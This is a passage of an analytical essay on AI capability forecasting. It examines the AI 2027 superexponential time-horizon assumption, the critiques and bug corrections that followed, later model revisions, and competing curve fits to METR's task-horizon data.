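The AI Futures Project later became more confident, partly because it had defined the horizon more precisely. A task's length is the time people need to complete it, not a measure of intrinsic difficulty such as the number of steps. To succeed, the AI system must finish as quickly as a person would, using no more than a proportionate share of the company's computing power. It therefore gets more time and computing power for longer tasks.

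Under this definition, the group considers three possibilities for an AI system that plans and corrects itself better than people do. Its success rate might rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or eventually drop below 80% on extremely long tasks. The horizon is finite only in the last case, which the group considers much less likely than the other two.

A thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times as fast as normal supports this view. In the time an ordinary coder takes to attempt a task once, a sped-up coder can attempt it 100 times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, and the coder can recognise a correct result, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^100. This exceeds 80% whenever p is above about 1.6%, so the sped-up coder would have an infinite 80% horizon if p stayed above that level for tasks of every length.

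Both conditions are doubtful for very long projects. A coder who misunderstands the goal of a ten-year project may misunderstand it on every attempt, and no one has measured p for tasks of that length. The group considers the conclusion less clear once human performance involves chance.

A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that a superhuman system only needs a horizon longer than what one person could achieve in a lifetime, so the horizon doesn't have to become infinite. Exponential growth can reach that length. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, just over 18 doublings from 15 minutes, and doubling every 4.5 months would get there in under seven years. However, large software projects already contain more work than one person can do in a lifetime. titotal had at first written that a thousand-year horizon would amount to superintelligence, but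 withdrew the remark after readers pointed out that some existing software took a thousand person-years to develop.

Even if the argument from infinity is right, it constrains only the end of the curve. Growth could remain almost exponential until shortly before AI systems surpass people at every task length, and then jump. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen, but its best guess is a more gradual transition, with the acceleration visible earlier. Kokotajlo adds that if a jump comes at an unknown time, the probability that it has happened by a given date still rises smoothly. This is a reasonable way to express uncertainty in a forecast, but it gives no reason to expect METR's data to bend smoothly upward.

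### When would the bend begin?

Lifland argues for an earlier bend on the grounds that short tasks mostly test specialised knowledge, while long tasks mostly test the ability to divide a project into parts, attempt each part, notice mistakes and revise the plan. People reuse these planning skills throughout a long project, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should therefore require less progress than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

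Lifland estimated how hard it is to go from one hour to four hours, from one week to four weeks, and from one year to four years, before working out what his estimates implied for the model. The first two estimates implied that each doubling needs about 7% less progress than the one before, and the last two implied about 30% less. A 30% reduction compounds over the five or six doublings between weeks and years, so going from one year to four years would need only about an eighth of the progress needed to go from one week to four weeks.

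By Lifland's own estimates, a constant percentage makes growth accelerate too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He expects substantial acceleration to begin only at horizons of weeks to months, beyond the range that METR can now measure reliably. He looked for a better, similarly simple function and did not find one.

The assumption gets some outside support from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an article by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. It argues that AI systems are already well into superexponential growth on software tasks whose results are easy to check. If a system keeps noticing and correcting its mistakes, a longer task takes more time but is not much more likely to fail. But the system has to recognise its mistakes, and the article says AI systems struggle to do this on many other kinds of task, where their judgment is poor. The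 argument may therefore hold only for some kinds of work.

A reader of the LessWrong copy, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, suggested the opposite, that progress could stall at some task length before resuming, because tasks of more than 12 or 48 hours might require ways of representing a problem that current systems lack. Lifland's argument depends on long tasks resembling one another more than short tasks do, which neither he nor his critics have measured.

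### Objections to the shape of the curve

One of titotal's objections follows from the closed form, in which the singularity date, T₀/a, does not depend on the starting horizon. The starting horizon could be one nanosecond and the required horizon a trillion years, and the curve would still become infinite 45 months later. A Reddit user had already changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

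The AI Futures Project replied that the starting horizon can't be changed without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, a system with a tiny horizon must have a longer doubling time. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. Under the 10% rule, the first of these would have to take about 16 years for the doubling time to be 4.5 months at 15 minutes, and the singularity would be more than 160 years away at the start.

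This answers the nanosecond example, because the insensitivity disappears once the starting horizon and the doubling time change together. But it also implies more than AI 2027 had claimed. If each horizon has its own doubling time, the rule should fit past models as well as future ones.

titotal also criticised the fixed value of 10%. The authors drew the first doubling time at random in each run, but used the same shrink rate in every superexponential run and gave no specific reason for it. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the singularity is 90 months away at a shrink rate of 5% and 30 months away at 15%. By the time the critique appeared, Lifland had already made the rate uncertain, in an update that another critic, Peter Johnson, had inspired. The change moved the median forecast by only about a month, probably because faster and slower rates partly cancel out in a median. titotal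 made a similar complaint about the starting horizon, fixed at exactly 15 minutes. The AI Futures Project called it plausible but expected little difference in the results.

The choice of function remains disputed. titotal fitted AI 2027's type of curve to METR's data, with the shrink rate, first doubling time and starting horizon as free parameters. The best fit had a shrink rate of 8.4%, and its horizon became infinite by 2030. Another three-parameter superexponential curve, which titotal called "quadexp", fitted almost equally well but put the horizon at only a few months in 2030.

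Lifland conceded in a comment on the critique that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary, but he found titotal's alternative less plausible. The AI Futures Project later listed the properties it wanted in a function, and the first was a singularity at a finite level of effective compute. It therefore required an infinite horizon because of its conceptual argument, so the model cannot count as separate evidence for one.

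Both sides agree that the data leave the forecast very uncertain. titotal drew six curves, each with a reason for trusting certain data points, and the resulting dates for the superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on the group's own blog. They disagree about how forecasters should respond. titotal holds that a model with nine parameters is too complicated for 11 data points and advises making plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that people who leave a factor out of the model will adjust for it by intuition anyway, and that writing the guesses down makes them easier to criticise.

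### Does the model fit the past?

titotal ran the model backwards with Jurkovic's median inputs to see whether it could reproduce past results. The superexponential path missed METR's earlier results badly, and the exponential path came closer but still didn't fit well. The model's multiplier for AI's effect on research speed was also wrong. It fell to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down, but Jurkovic estimated that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

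The AI Futures Project traced much of the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed that AI provides, from 0.1 now to 7.5 at the superhuman coder. The code interpolated the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. If s is the fraction of the distance already covered, the two formulas for the pace of algorithmic research are

published: 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^s

intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^s

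Halfway to the superhuman coder, the published formula multiplies the pace of progress by 3.06, and the intended one by 1.87. Over the whole distance, the intended formula shortens the wait to about 65% of what it would be without the speedup, rather than 52%. Its multiplier also never falls below 1 when the formula is extended into the past. The AI Futures Project found that the correction alone moved the median forecast nine months later, and it paid titotal $500 for pointing out errors.

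Correcting the bug also reversed the comparison with METR's past results. The superexponential path now fitted them much better, while the exponential path fitted the three earliest models worse. The authors had not checked the fit before publication and put it down largely to luck. They also noted that METR's series combines three sets of tasks with different properties, and concluded that the data were not strong evidence for or against superexponential growth.

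Their caution is justified, because changing the formula for research assistance alone changed which growth path matched the past. A backward run therefore tests the growth rule and the research formula together, and a good match could come from two errors that offset each other.

### Counting the same acceleration twice

titotal complained that the model squeezed the superexponential path twice, once by shortening the doublings and again by speeding up research. The authors see these as separate effects. The growth rule describes how much progress a doubling requires, and the research multiplier describes how much progress fits into a month. Including both is consistent as long as neither already contains part of the other.

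The April 2025 model partly double-counted AI's help with research. It multiplied the 2024 pace of research by 1.1 to represent that help, but the AI Futures Project later estimated that AI was already speeding up research by 3% to 8% during 2024. The project now says the multiplication made no sense. The model also used METR's recent data twice, first to shorten the initial doubling time from seven months to 4.5, and again as a reason to expect doubling times to keep shrinking. titotal objected to the first use because a fast recent rate may be temporary, and a long forecast needs the long-run rate. The AI Futures Project added a note saying it had extended the current rate as a long-term trend.

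The overlap was clearest in AI 2027's second method, called benchmarks and gaps. This method estimates when AI systems will score about as well as the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, then adds the time needed to cope with longer projects, larger codebases, vaguer instructions and other difficulties of real work. For the period after RE-Bench, AI 2027 lowered the median doubling time to about three months, partly because growth might have been superexponential until then. It used this shorter doubling time on the exponential path too, even though the doubling time on that path is constant by definition. The AI Futures Project accepted that this was a poor way to handle the two cases, but said it made little difference because horizons mattered less in this method.

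Lifland and titotal also disagreed about the RE-Bench forecast. AI 2027 had fitted an S-curve to past scores, with a ceiling of about 2.0 set by judgment. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve showed AI systems already close to their maximum. Lifland rejected that result because the fitted ceiling was about 0.5 and METR's reference solutions scored 1.0. He had the better evidence on this point. But titotal was right that the simulation used the forecasters' own dates for reaching the target score and never used the fitted curve directly. The AI Futures Project has since dropped RE-Bench from its model.

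It also accepted that "exponential" was a confusing name for a path that accelerates once AI helps with research. The text now specifies that the growth paths describe progress before any such help.

### The graph that did not come from the model

AI 2027's website showed a steeply rising curve through METR's data, with a note that each doubling gets 15% easier. titotal found that no version of the model had produced this curve, though readers could easily take it for the model's forecast. The model used 10%, not 15%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest systems, and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the scenario.

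The authors later found another error themselves. The plotting code had applied the 15% reduction to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of doublings of the horizon. The resulting curve rose faster in 2025 than nearly all the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the scenario. The AI Futures Project apologised for the bug, agreed that it should have used a real simulation or labelled the graph more clearly, and published a revised version.

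The AI Futures Project still disputes how much the mistake mattered. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027 with others, had cited new OpenAI results that landed near the curve as support for their forecast, though Kokotajlo called it far too early to judge. The group says the real simulations predicted lower horizons for 2025, so the same results would have looked like even better evidence for an early superhuman coder. That may be true, but the group concedes that such results are mostly evidence of how fast horizons are growing, and little evidence of whether that growth is superexponential.

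Corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, together with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder on the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the change came from revising how the model treats AI's effect on research. The superexponential path stayed in the model.

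### How later versions treat the assumption

Lifland's first revision, dated May 2025 and made public in June, allowed superexponential growth to start late. A new parameter, superexponential_schedule_months, lists horizons and the probability that acceleration has begun by each one. In 25% of runs the horizon accelerates from the start, and in 10% growth is subexponential. In the rest the horizon grows exponentially at first, and the chance of a switch to superexponential growth rises as it lengthens. One possible switching point, at about seven and a half working hours, has a probability of roughly 15%.

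titotal found this hard to justify. If growth is still exponential today, the recent speed-up cannot be evidence that acceleration has begun. Yet the new version made superexponential growth more likely in the long run, at around 90%. Lifland answered that the argument is much stronger at long horizons. Going from 100 to 1,000 years seems far easier than going from one day to ten, while the comparison between days and weeks is less clear. The schedule fits that reasoning better than the original rule, but no measurement determines its probabilities. It moved the median on the time-horizon method back by about five months, while a better treatment of diminishing returns to research moved it by 13.

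In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both original methods with its AI Futures Model, which plots the growth path against effective compute instead of time. The model expresses the assumption in one parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", d. Each doubling of the horizon requires d times as many orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute as the one before. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if d is below 1 and subexponential if d is above 1. The original 10% rule corresponds to a d of 0.9, and Lifland's new median was 0.92.

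If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the formula T₀/a still applies, with a = 1 − d. The authors' estimate of the current doubling time had by then risen to about 5.5 months. With d = 0.92, this puts the singularity 69 months away instead of 45. The model's actual dates differ because growth in computing power and staff may slow while AI speeds up research.

With median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the April 2025 model did on its superexponential path. The weaker growth rule explains little of this delay. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years to a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives, and about a year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, to the computing power that experiments need, and to revised inputs, mostly for the horizon. Meanwhile, Lifland had become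 more confident in superexponential growth, and he said he should have given it a probability above 45% in the first place.

The new model's results depend heavily on the assumption. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model predicts this milestone in 2029. Switching to exponential growth and changing nothing else delays it to 2034. With exponential growth and a doubling time of four months, roughly the pace since 2024, the date is 2030. A faster current rate can therefore make up for almost all of the missing acceleration, at least up to the automated coder. Doubt about whether the recent pace in METR's data will last should make a forecaster about as unsure of the date as doubt about superexponential growth.

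In the next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5, after METR had enlarged its task suite and evaluated newer models. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. If d is still 0.92, the shorter doubling times alone bring the singularity from 69 months away to between 50 and 56.

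Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree widely about the time horizon an automated coder needs. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's median as one year and Lifland's as 125 years, both at 80% reliability. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's delays the model's forecast for the automated coder by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. The seven doublings between the two figures would take 31 months at a steady doubling time of 4.5 months. Shrinking doubling times and help from AI research make the forecast less sensitive to the required horizon, but heavily dependent on d and the research multiplier.

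Kokotajlo warned in December 2025 that METR might have to give up measuring horizons by 2027, because it costs more to build longer tasks and time people doing them. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing exponentially or rising towards infinity. He thought that coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, would be a better trend to extrapolate if there were enough good studies of it. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update added forecasting methods that use uplift and revenue.

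## Which curves fit the task-horizon data?

Analysts have fitted at least six kinds of curve to METR's time horizons, and at different times have preferred the exponential, the hyperbola and the S-curve. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured the errors of their fits. When one analyst used the same method to fit several growth curves to the same task results, the curves fit almost equally well.

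### METR's comparison

Kwa and colleagues compared three curves in an appendix to METR's original paper: a straight line in minutes, a hyperbola and an exponential. They judged the straight line and the hyperbola poor fits. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, whichever data and method they used. R² here is the share of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon that a fitted curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

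The exponential fit's R² of 0.96 mostly reflects how far the horizons rose, so it is not close to proof of exponential growth. The horizons doubled about 12 times from GPT-2 to o3, and any steadily rising line would account for most of an increase that large. If they were spread evenly over those 12 doublings, an R² of 0.96 would still leave a typical model off the line by a factor of about 1.6. Errors of that size could easily hide acceleration. Even a noiseless series that follows AI 2027's 10% rule for 12 doublings, sampled at even intervals, gives an R² of about 0.97 when a straight line is fitted to its logarithms.

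How poorly a hyperbola fits also depends on its exponent q. The curve bends sharply when q is small and is close to an exponential when q is large. In the closed form of the 10% rule, H₀/(1 − t/t_s)^q, setting t_s to q/k keeps the initial growth rate at k, and the expression then approaches H₀e^(kt) as q rises. Evidence against a hyperbola with a q of 1 or 2 is therefore only weak evidence against one with a q of 6.6, the value that the 10% rule implies.

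Kwa and colleagues considered more flexible curves but chose not to fit them. They had only about a dozen frontier models, and they expected additional parameters to fit the noise instead of improving predictions. They pointed out that a double exponential can never fit worse than an exponential, because it can imitate one as closely as one likes. They also saw no sign of levelling off in the data, which made it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau" using an S-curve. These are sensible reasons to use the simplest adequate curve in a short-term forecast. However, METR compared the exponential with only two other curves, both of which fit worse, and never measured how well the gentler alternatives fit.

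### Errors in hours and errors in logarithms

Soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong reported that a hyperbola fit METR's data much better than an exponential. The idea came from condensed matter physics, where some quantities become infinite at a critical point and vary as a power of the distance to it. Because the exponents in physical systems are usually around 1, the contributor focused on hyperbolas with a q of 1, 2 or 3. With a q of 1, the squared error was about a third of the exponential's, and larger values of q fit even better. All three curves had singularities by late 2026.

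Another contributor read the published code and found that it fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves, but the exponential by minimising squared errors in their logarithms. The code then scored both curves by their squared errors in the horizons, which only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise. The contributor refitted each curve both ways. The table gives the total squared error of each fit, in squared hours.

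| Curve | Fitted to the horizons | Fitted to their logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.107 | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola with q = 2 | 0.209 | about 6.9 |

The original post had in effect compared the hyperbola's error of 0.209 with the exponential's 1.29, but those figures come from different columns. The exponential has the smaller error in each column. Both curves have two parameters, so neither had an advantage in flexibility. The first contributor accepted the correction and added a note that the hypothesis had no empirical support so far.

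An earlier comment by the second contributor gives the hyperbola's error as 0.141 instead of 0.209. Refitting the curves to METR's horizons as of August 2025 gives errors of 0.209 for q = 2, about 0.16 for q = 3 and 0.141 for q = 4, so the lower figure probably comes from a hyperbola with a different exponent. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

These errors also explain why the fits in the original post kept improving as q increased to 40. The sequence 0.209, 0.16, 0.141 approaches the exponential's 0.107. A hyperbola with a q of 40 is nearly an exponential, so the improvement was evidence against the sharp bend that the post was meant to find.

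The choice between fitting in hours and fitting in logarithms determines which models the curve has to pass close to. Suppose a curve misses every horizon by 20%. The error is 0.4 seconds for GPT-2, which has a horizon of two seconds, and about 27 minutes for GPT-5, which has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Squaring the errors makes GPT-5's count about 17 million times as much as GPT-2's. In a fit in hours, models from before 2024 therefore have almost no effect, and the curve follows the last few points. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% miss counts the same for every model.

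When curves are fitted in hours, the result can depend heavily on a single model. METR at that time estimated o3's horizon at about an hour and a half, roughly 15 minutes above the best exponential and 22 minutes above the best hyperbola with a q of 2. This point accounts for more than 60% of each curve's total squared error. A slightly different estimate for o3 could have considerably changed the exponential's lead.

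The uncertainty in METR's estimates is closer to a constant percentage across models than to a constant number of minutes, so least squares is better suited to the logarithm of the time horizon than to the horizon in hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the error from the choice of tasks alone is often a factor of two in either direction. That means a range of one to four hours for a two-hour horizon, and one to four seconds for a two-second horizon.

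A logarithmic fit gives full weight to the oldest models, whose horizons are among the least reliable. GPT-2 could not use the software that lets later models act as agents, so METR recorded many of its results as failures without running the tasks. METR no longer had access to the original GPT-3, so it tested a substitute. These two models are the only points at the far left of the plot, where a point most affects the shape of the curve. A better fit would use logarithms but give less weight to the models METR measured least precisely. None of the fits to the published horizons described here does this.

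The second contributor also fitted a double exponential and an S-curve. The double exponential looked almost the same as the exponential and had a similar error, but predicted much faster growth. The S-curve, which had more parameters, had a smaller error than the exponential and predicted much slower growth. The correction therefore removed the evidence for a sharply bending hyperbola, but it didn't show that growth was exponential.

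### An S-curve past its midpoint

The same problem of scale affects the best-known argument that growth is already slowing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses METR's horizons for 15 state-of-the-art models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. It fits a three-parameter logistic S-curve by minimising squared errors in minutes. The fitted curve's inflection point, when growth in minutes per month peaks, is June 6, 2025.

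A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The fitted curve's inflection point is in mid-2025, when the longest horizon METR had measured was between 1.5 and 2 hours, so the curve implies that horizons will never go much beyond 3 or 4 hours. METR has since measured horizons several times that long.

Measured in minutes, the curve fits the data well. On a plot with a linear scale, the models from o1-preview onwards lie close to a straight line, like the middle section of an S-curve. But the earlier models have almost no effect on the fit. A logistic curve with that inflection date, drawn through the later points, gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than a minute, against METR's estimate of about five minutes. It gives GPT-2 a horizon of around a thousandth of a second or less, against two seconds. Both misses add very little to the squared error in minutes, although the curve's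 value for GPT-2 is too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon is the base model's ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. The boost is absent in models that do not reason before answering. They tried three shapes for the two parts: S-curves, exponentials and splines, which are flexible curves made of joined polynomials. The table lists the errors they report, and the last column gives the square root of each as a typical miss in minutes.

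| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared errors in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| METR's exponential | Squared errors in logarithms | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | Probability of the task results | 204 | 14 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | Probability of the task results | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Probability of the task results | 2,875 | 54 |

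Only the single S-curve was fitted by minimising the error shown in the table. Ge and colleagues say that the figures for their S-curve and METR's exponential are not directly comparable, and in their limitations they call the comparison across methods unfair. The product of two exponentials in the last row includes METR's exponential as a special case, since the reasoning part can shrink to nothing. If both fits had minimised squared errors in minutes, the product's error could not have been larger than the exponential's. It is more than eight times as large, so the table reflects the fitting methods at least as much as the shapes of the curves.

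The three versions of the two-part model did share a method, and among them the S-curves had the smallest error. This is better evidence for a slowdown than the single S-curve provides, but it is still limited because Ge and colleagues scored every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and chose the shapes and the number of parts in advance. They also prove that multiplying several S-curves with staggered midpoints gives growth that is exponential at first, then slows as the parts level off one by one, and finally stops. Growth that looks exponential could therefore come from a series of separate advances, each with its own limit. The data do not show how many more such advances will follow. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a plateau in their model unless another breakthrough occurs.

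Their two models also give different dates for when progress slows. The single S-curve puts the slowdown in June 2025. In the two-part model, the base part passes its midpoint on November 21, 2024, and the reasoning part on June 6, 2026, more than six months after the last model in the data. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. A midpoint estimated beyond the data is unreliable because, as Sandberg and colleagues explained, early measurements contain little information about a ceiling.

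Ge and colleagues wrongly write that METR had fitted an S-curve, found its inflection point far in the future and ruled out an early plateau on that basis. METR's appendix instead says that nobody can predict a plateau from data that show no sign of one. This is close to what Ge and colleagues conclude. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their S-curve as a competing hypothesis, although their abstract says more bluntly that the data do not support exponential growth.

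### A price for extra parameters

Curves with different numbers of parameters need a score that penalises the extra ones, as in Epoch AI's test for a break in trend. The best known is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted curve assigns to the observed data. A lower AIC is better. Each extra parameter adds 2 points to the AIC, so including it lowers the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1. For small samples, statisticians add a correction of 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of data points. With about a dozen points, a curve's third parameter then adds about 3.5 points instead of 2.

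*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post, used the small-sample version of AIC to compare a two-parameter exponential with a three-parameter hyperbola on METR's 50% horizons up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The exponential got an Akaike weight of 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45. Akaike weights convert differences in AIC into shares of support that add up to 1.

Those weights correspond to a difference of only 0.4 points. The hyperbola must have fit the data more closely than the exponential, because it finished only 0.4 points behind despite a penalty of more than two points for its extra parameter. The post takes this as support for an exponential trend in METR's measure, but odds of 11 to 9 barely favor it. The post found a strong preference for a hyperbola only with a different measure, which compares AI systems with METR's human participants.

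A few months before this near-tie, the hyperbola clearly lost a comparison on LessWrong, but that comparison fixed q at 2. Letting q vary adds a third parameter, which allows the curve to bend as gently as the data require. The later comparison also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because of problems with METR's measurements of them. The post warns that its scores are quite sensitive to which models it includes. The ranking is weak evidence about growth if leaving out two doubtful points can affect it.

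These comparisons also relied on METR's published horizons being accurate, and all of them predate the March 2026 correction. If errors in the horizons create a false bend in the trend, penalizing extra parameters cannot remove it.

### Fitting the task results directly

Analysts can avoid some of these difficulties by fitting a growth curve to the successes and failures themselves, without first reducing each AI model to a single horizon. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, does this with an item response model, the kind of statistical model that examiners use to grade students and questions together. In its standard form, the probability that a student answers a question correctly is

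p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a, called discrimination, says how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks.

METR's regression treats tasks of equal length as equally hard, while the item response model lets their difficulty vary. In the fitted model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23. The model also assumes that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, but Nguyen and Fithian found it nearly flat for tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes.

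The analysis then models ability as a function of release date, with random variation because models released on the same day differ in ability. It fits four trends. Because ability is on a logarithmic time scale, a linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic trend adds a constant upward bend, which makes growth superexponential but without a singularity. A power-law trend can bend either way, and a saturating trend levels off. The data come from METR's enlarged suite and end with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

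All four trends are fitted to the same task results with the same likelihood, so none has the advantage that Ge and colleagues' S-curve had. The analysis compares them by leave-one-out prediction. In principle, the analyst removes one result, fits the model to the rest, and records the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the missing result. The sum of these logarithms over all results is the model's score, and higher is better. The score needs no separate penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that fits noise will predict the missing results badly.

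The four scores are within about six points of one another. All four trends also score about 0.067 on a simpler test, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

The near-tie is partly due to how the trends were tested. If the test leaves out one AI model's result on one task at a time, as is usual, the model's results on other tasks still give a quite precise estimate of its ability, so the trend has little effect on the prediction. Leaving out entire AI models, especially the newest, would test the trends more severely, but it would leave only a handful of predictions to score. The near-equal scores therefore show that each trend is compatible with the task results, but they are weaker evidence that the trends would forecast new models equally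 well.

The forecasts differ by years. The table gives the average date at which each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. Lifland thought an automated coder might need a 125-year horizon, but at 80% reliability. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true date with 95% probability if the model and its prior assumptions are right.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
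|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic trends reach a one-month horizon ten months apart. They reach a 125-year horizon more than two and a half years apart, and each trend's average date falls outside the other's interval. The interval for any single trend leaves out the uncertainty about which trend is right. For the 125-year horizon, the linear trend alone gives a range of 28 months, but the same data are consistent with any date from 2028 on, or with never reaching that horizon.

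Even these intervals are too narrow, a limitation acknowledged in the analysis, because it treats the time humans take on each task as exact. An AI coding assistant chose the prior assumptions, which were not tested. A linear trend fitted to the data gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), and the power-law fit gives some support for exponential or faster growth over slower growth. When the trend included a singularity, the data barely changed the date assumed for it at the start.

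### Would the older models settle it?

Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original paper, objected that the reanalysis used only the newer suite, although METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that the quadratic and saturating trends would fit the whole period badly, leaving only the linear trend and a power law that bends slightly upward. A longer series should make curvature easier to detect, since different curves have more time to separate.

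Repeating the analysis with all of METR's models brought the scores even closer together, within about three points. This does not entirely refute Kwa, because the leave-one-out test is insensitive to the trend. In the longer series, however, ability rises slowly in the older models and faster from about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, and no single smooth trend fits that bend well. According to the reanalysis, the older models are of doubtful value for forecasting anyway. If growth changed pace in 2024, data from 2019 are of little use for determining its shape since then.

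Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR and has built a Bayesian version of its model, raised a different problem. The reanalysis treats measured and estimated human task times alike, although METR's records distinguish them, so errors in the estimates look like real variation in difficulty. He recalled that, for tasks with both, only about 60% of estimates fell within a factor of three of the measured time. Barry thinks this helps explain the reanalysis's very low 80% horizons. For the newest model it covered, the original version put the 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task at about five minutes, compared with METR's 42.

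That dispute affects forecast dates more than the shape of the curve, because it concerns the level of the whole trend. In the reanalysis, using the 80% horizon for randomly chosen tasks, which is lower than the one for tasks of average difficulty, delays the 125-year horizon by about 1.7 years with a linear trend. The delay is only about 0.9 years with an equal mix of the quadratic and power-law trends, because faster growth closes the gap sooner.

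Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, followed up both points in a later comment on the analysis. He added a model of the errors in human times and fitted a trend with a single break, which the original analysis had left out to save computing time. Kwa and colleagues had recommended in 2025 formally testing for such a break if the faster growth of 2024 continued. The best-fitting break was in early 2024, when the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14.

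Korenblit compared the broken trend with the linear one using stacking, which looks for the mixture of models that best predicts held-out results. The broken trend got 64% of the weight in the best mixture, which is not a 64% probability that growth changed pace. The two trends predicted the results almost equally well, and he called the outcome "a lean, not a clear win".

His other result shows that leave-one-out scores can be decisive when there is enough data. Using METR's individual timings, he compared three distributions for how people's times on the same task vary. The best, which allows for occasional very large deviations, beat the log-normal by 67 points and the third distribution by 122. METR has hundreds of these timings but only about 15 state-of-the-art AI models from which to judge a trend, and the scores of the four growth curves differ by at most six points.

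## Why can a short, noisy series not tell the curves apart?

Over a few years, an exponential and a gently accelerating curve differ by less than the error in a typical measurement of AI capability. With 14 models spread over three years, a standard test would detect the acceleration in AI 2027's 10% rule only about one time in five. Covering more years would help much more than adding models. But the errors in real series don't fully meet the standard formula's assumptions.

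### A straight line plus a small bend

Any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, which rises by 1 with each doubling, and let x be the time in years from the middle of the observed window. Over a short window, every smooth growth curve is then close to

y ≈ a + gx + cx²

Here a is the level at mid-window, g is the growth rate there in doublings per year, and c is the size of the bend. The curvature, or yearly change in the growth rate, is 2c. An exponential has a c of zero. An S-curve has a negative c, which stays close to zero while the quantity is far below its ceiling. For a hyperbola with exponent q,

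c = g² ln 2/(2q)

Suppose the horizon doubles twice a year at mid-window. Under the 10% rule, where q is about 6.6, c is then about 0.21. Over a three-year window centred on that date, the doubling time falls from 7.9 months to 4.1. Despite this change, the best-fitting straight line stays close to the accelerating curve. The curve runs about a quarter above the line at both ends of the window and about a tenth below it in the middle.

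Curves with the same bend can later diverge widely. A double exponential whose growth rate rises by 21% a year has the same c as the hyperbola, 0.21, at two doublings a year. When the two curves also have the same level and slope, they differ by less than 2% throughout the three-year window. But the hyperbola reaches infinity a little over three years after the window ends, while the double exponential always stays finite.

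### How much data would it take?

Whether the data can reveal a bend depends on how precisely they determine c. Suppose an analyst has n models released at even intervals over T years, and each measured horizon misses the true curve by an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ doublings. The standard error of c, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is then

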